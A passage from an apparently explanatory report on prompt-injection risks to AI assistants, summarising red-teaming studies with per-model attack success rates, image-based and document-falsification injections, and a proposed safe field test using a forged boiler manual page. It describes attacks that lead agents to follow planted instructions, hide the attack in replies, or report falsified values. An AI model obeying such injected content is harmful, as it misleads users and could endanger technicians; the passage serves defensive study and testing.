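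Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that an outsider would have to find out. The injected text was also always in the model's context, so it didn't have to be retrieved. The test was harder than a real attack in one respect, because in nearly all scenarios the agent's reply also had to hide the attack. The models date from 2025, and most ran without their reasoning modes, so newer products could do better or worse.

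Eight of the 41 scenarios used agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The injected text appeared in places such as advertisements and sidebars. These scenarios are the closest to a planted image with readable instructions, but the headline rates combine them with 33 scenarios about tools and code, so the rates don't show whether the models resisted instructions in pictures better, as Liu and colleagues' results would suggest.

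Resistance also depends on what the attacker asks for. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models use to write compliance records.

| Model | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 is the only recent model, and attacks on it succeeded 10.7 percent of the time on average, with large differences between types. Commands to override its task never worked, attempts to extract data worked 2 percent of the time, and attempts to break the record's format or suppress information worked at most 5 percent of the time, so at least one other type of attack must have worked far more often. With GPT-4o, attempts to falsify the record succeeded every time, compared with 30 percent for override commands.

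Falsification is the result that matters most for the heating company, because an attacker can get a wrong pressure into an answer without taking over the assistant. Training a model to ignore commands in documents may not help, because the forged boiler page contains only a number, which the assistant is supposed to report.

### What a convincing field test would contain

In a good field test, testers would have the operator's permission to plant images through routes open to real users, such as a shared folder, a support ticket or a product listing. They would leave the product's normal settings and checks in place. For every attempt, they would record whether the system accepted, indexed and retrieved the image, and whether it followed the image's instructions. These measurements would replace the invented values of $w$ and $g$.

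The heating company could run such a test safely with an invented boiler. It could add several consistent manual pages for the boiler, plant one forged page with a different valve pressure, and have employees who don't know which page is false write the questions. The forged page would have to compete with the consistent ones, as it would in a real attack, and no technician could set a real valve to the wrong pressure because the boiler doesn't exist.

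The company would need to ask the same questions before planting the page, to see how often the wrong answer appears anyway. People should read the replies and separate those that endorse the false pressure from those that only mention it. Running the same test with the false claim in plain text would show whether the image made a difference.

The number of trials also matters. If none of 60 independent attempts succeeded, the company could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 5 percent, but if it made only ten attempts and all failed, the rate could still be above 25 percent. The testers would need to use different pages and questions, because asking one question 60 times about the same forged page wouldn't count as 60 independent attempts. They would also have to repeat the test after major updates, since vendors can change how a product handles images at any time.

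No published test of planted images appears to meet these conditions. Trail of Bits attacked working products with images, but the user supplied each image directly. The EchoLeak and GeminiJack demonstrations included retrieval in working products, but they used text and had no reported success rates.

A public competition now comes closer to testing deployed systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, says that the competition Dziemian and colleagues reported on has held new rounds, most recently in August 2026. Its organiser, Gray Swan, has also set up a three-week bounty for injection attacks on production agent harnesses. The report calls it the "largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date", though Reflection is one of the sponsors.

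The bounty could show how well finished products resist skilled attackers who try repeatedly. It would test planted-image attacks only if participants had to get an image into a collection and wait for someone else's question to retrieve it. A bounty for injected instructions also wouldn't cover a forged page without instructions.
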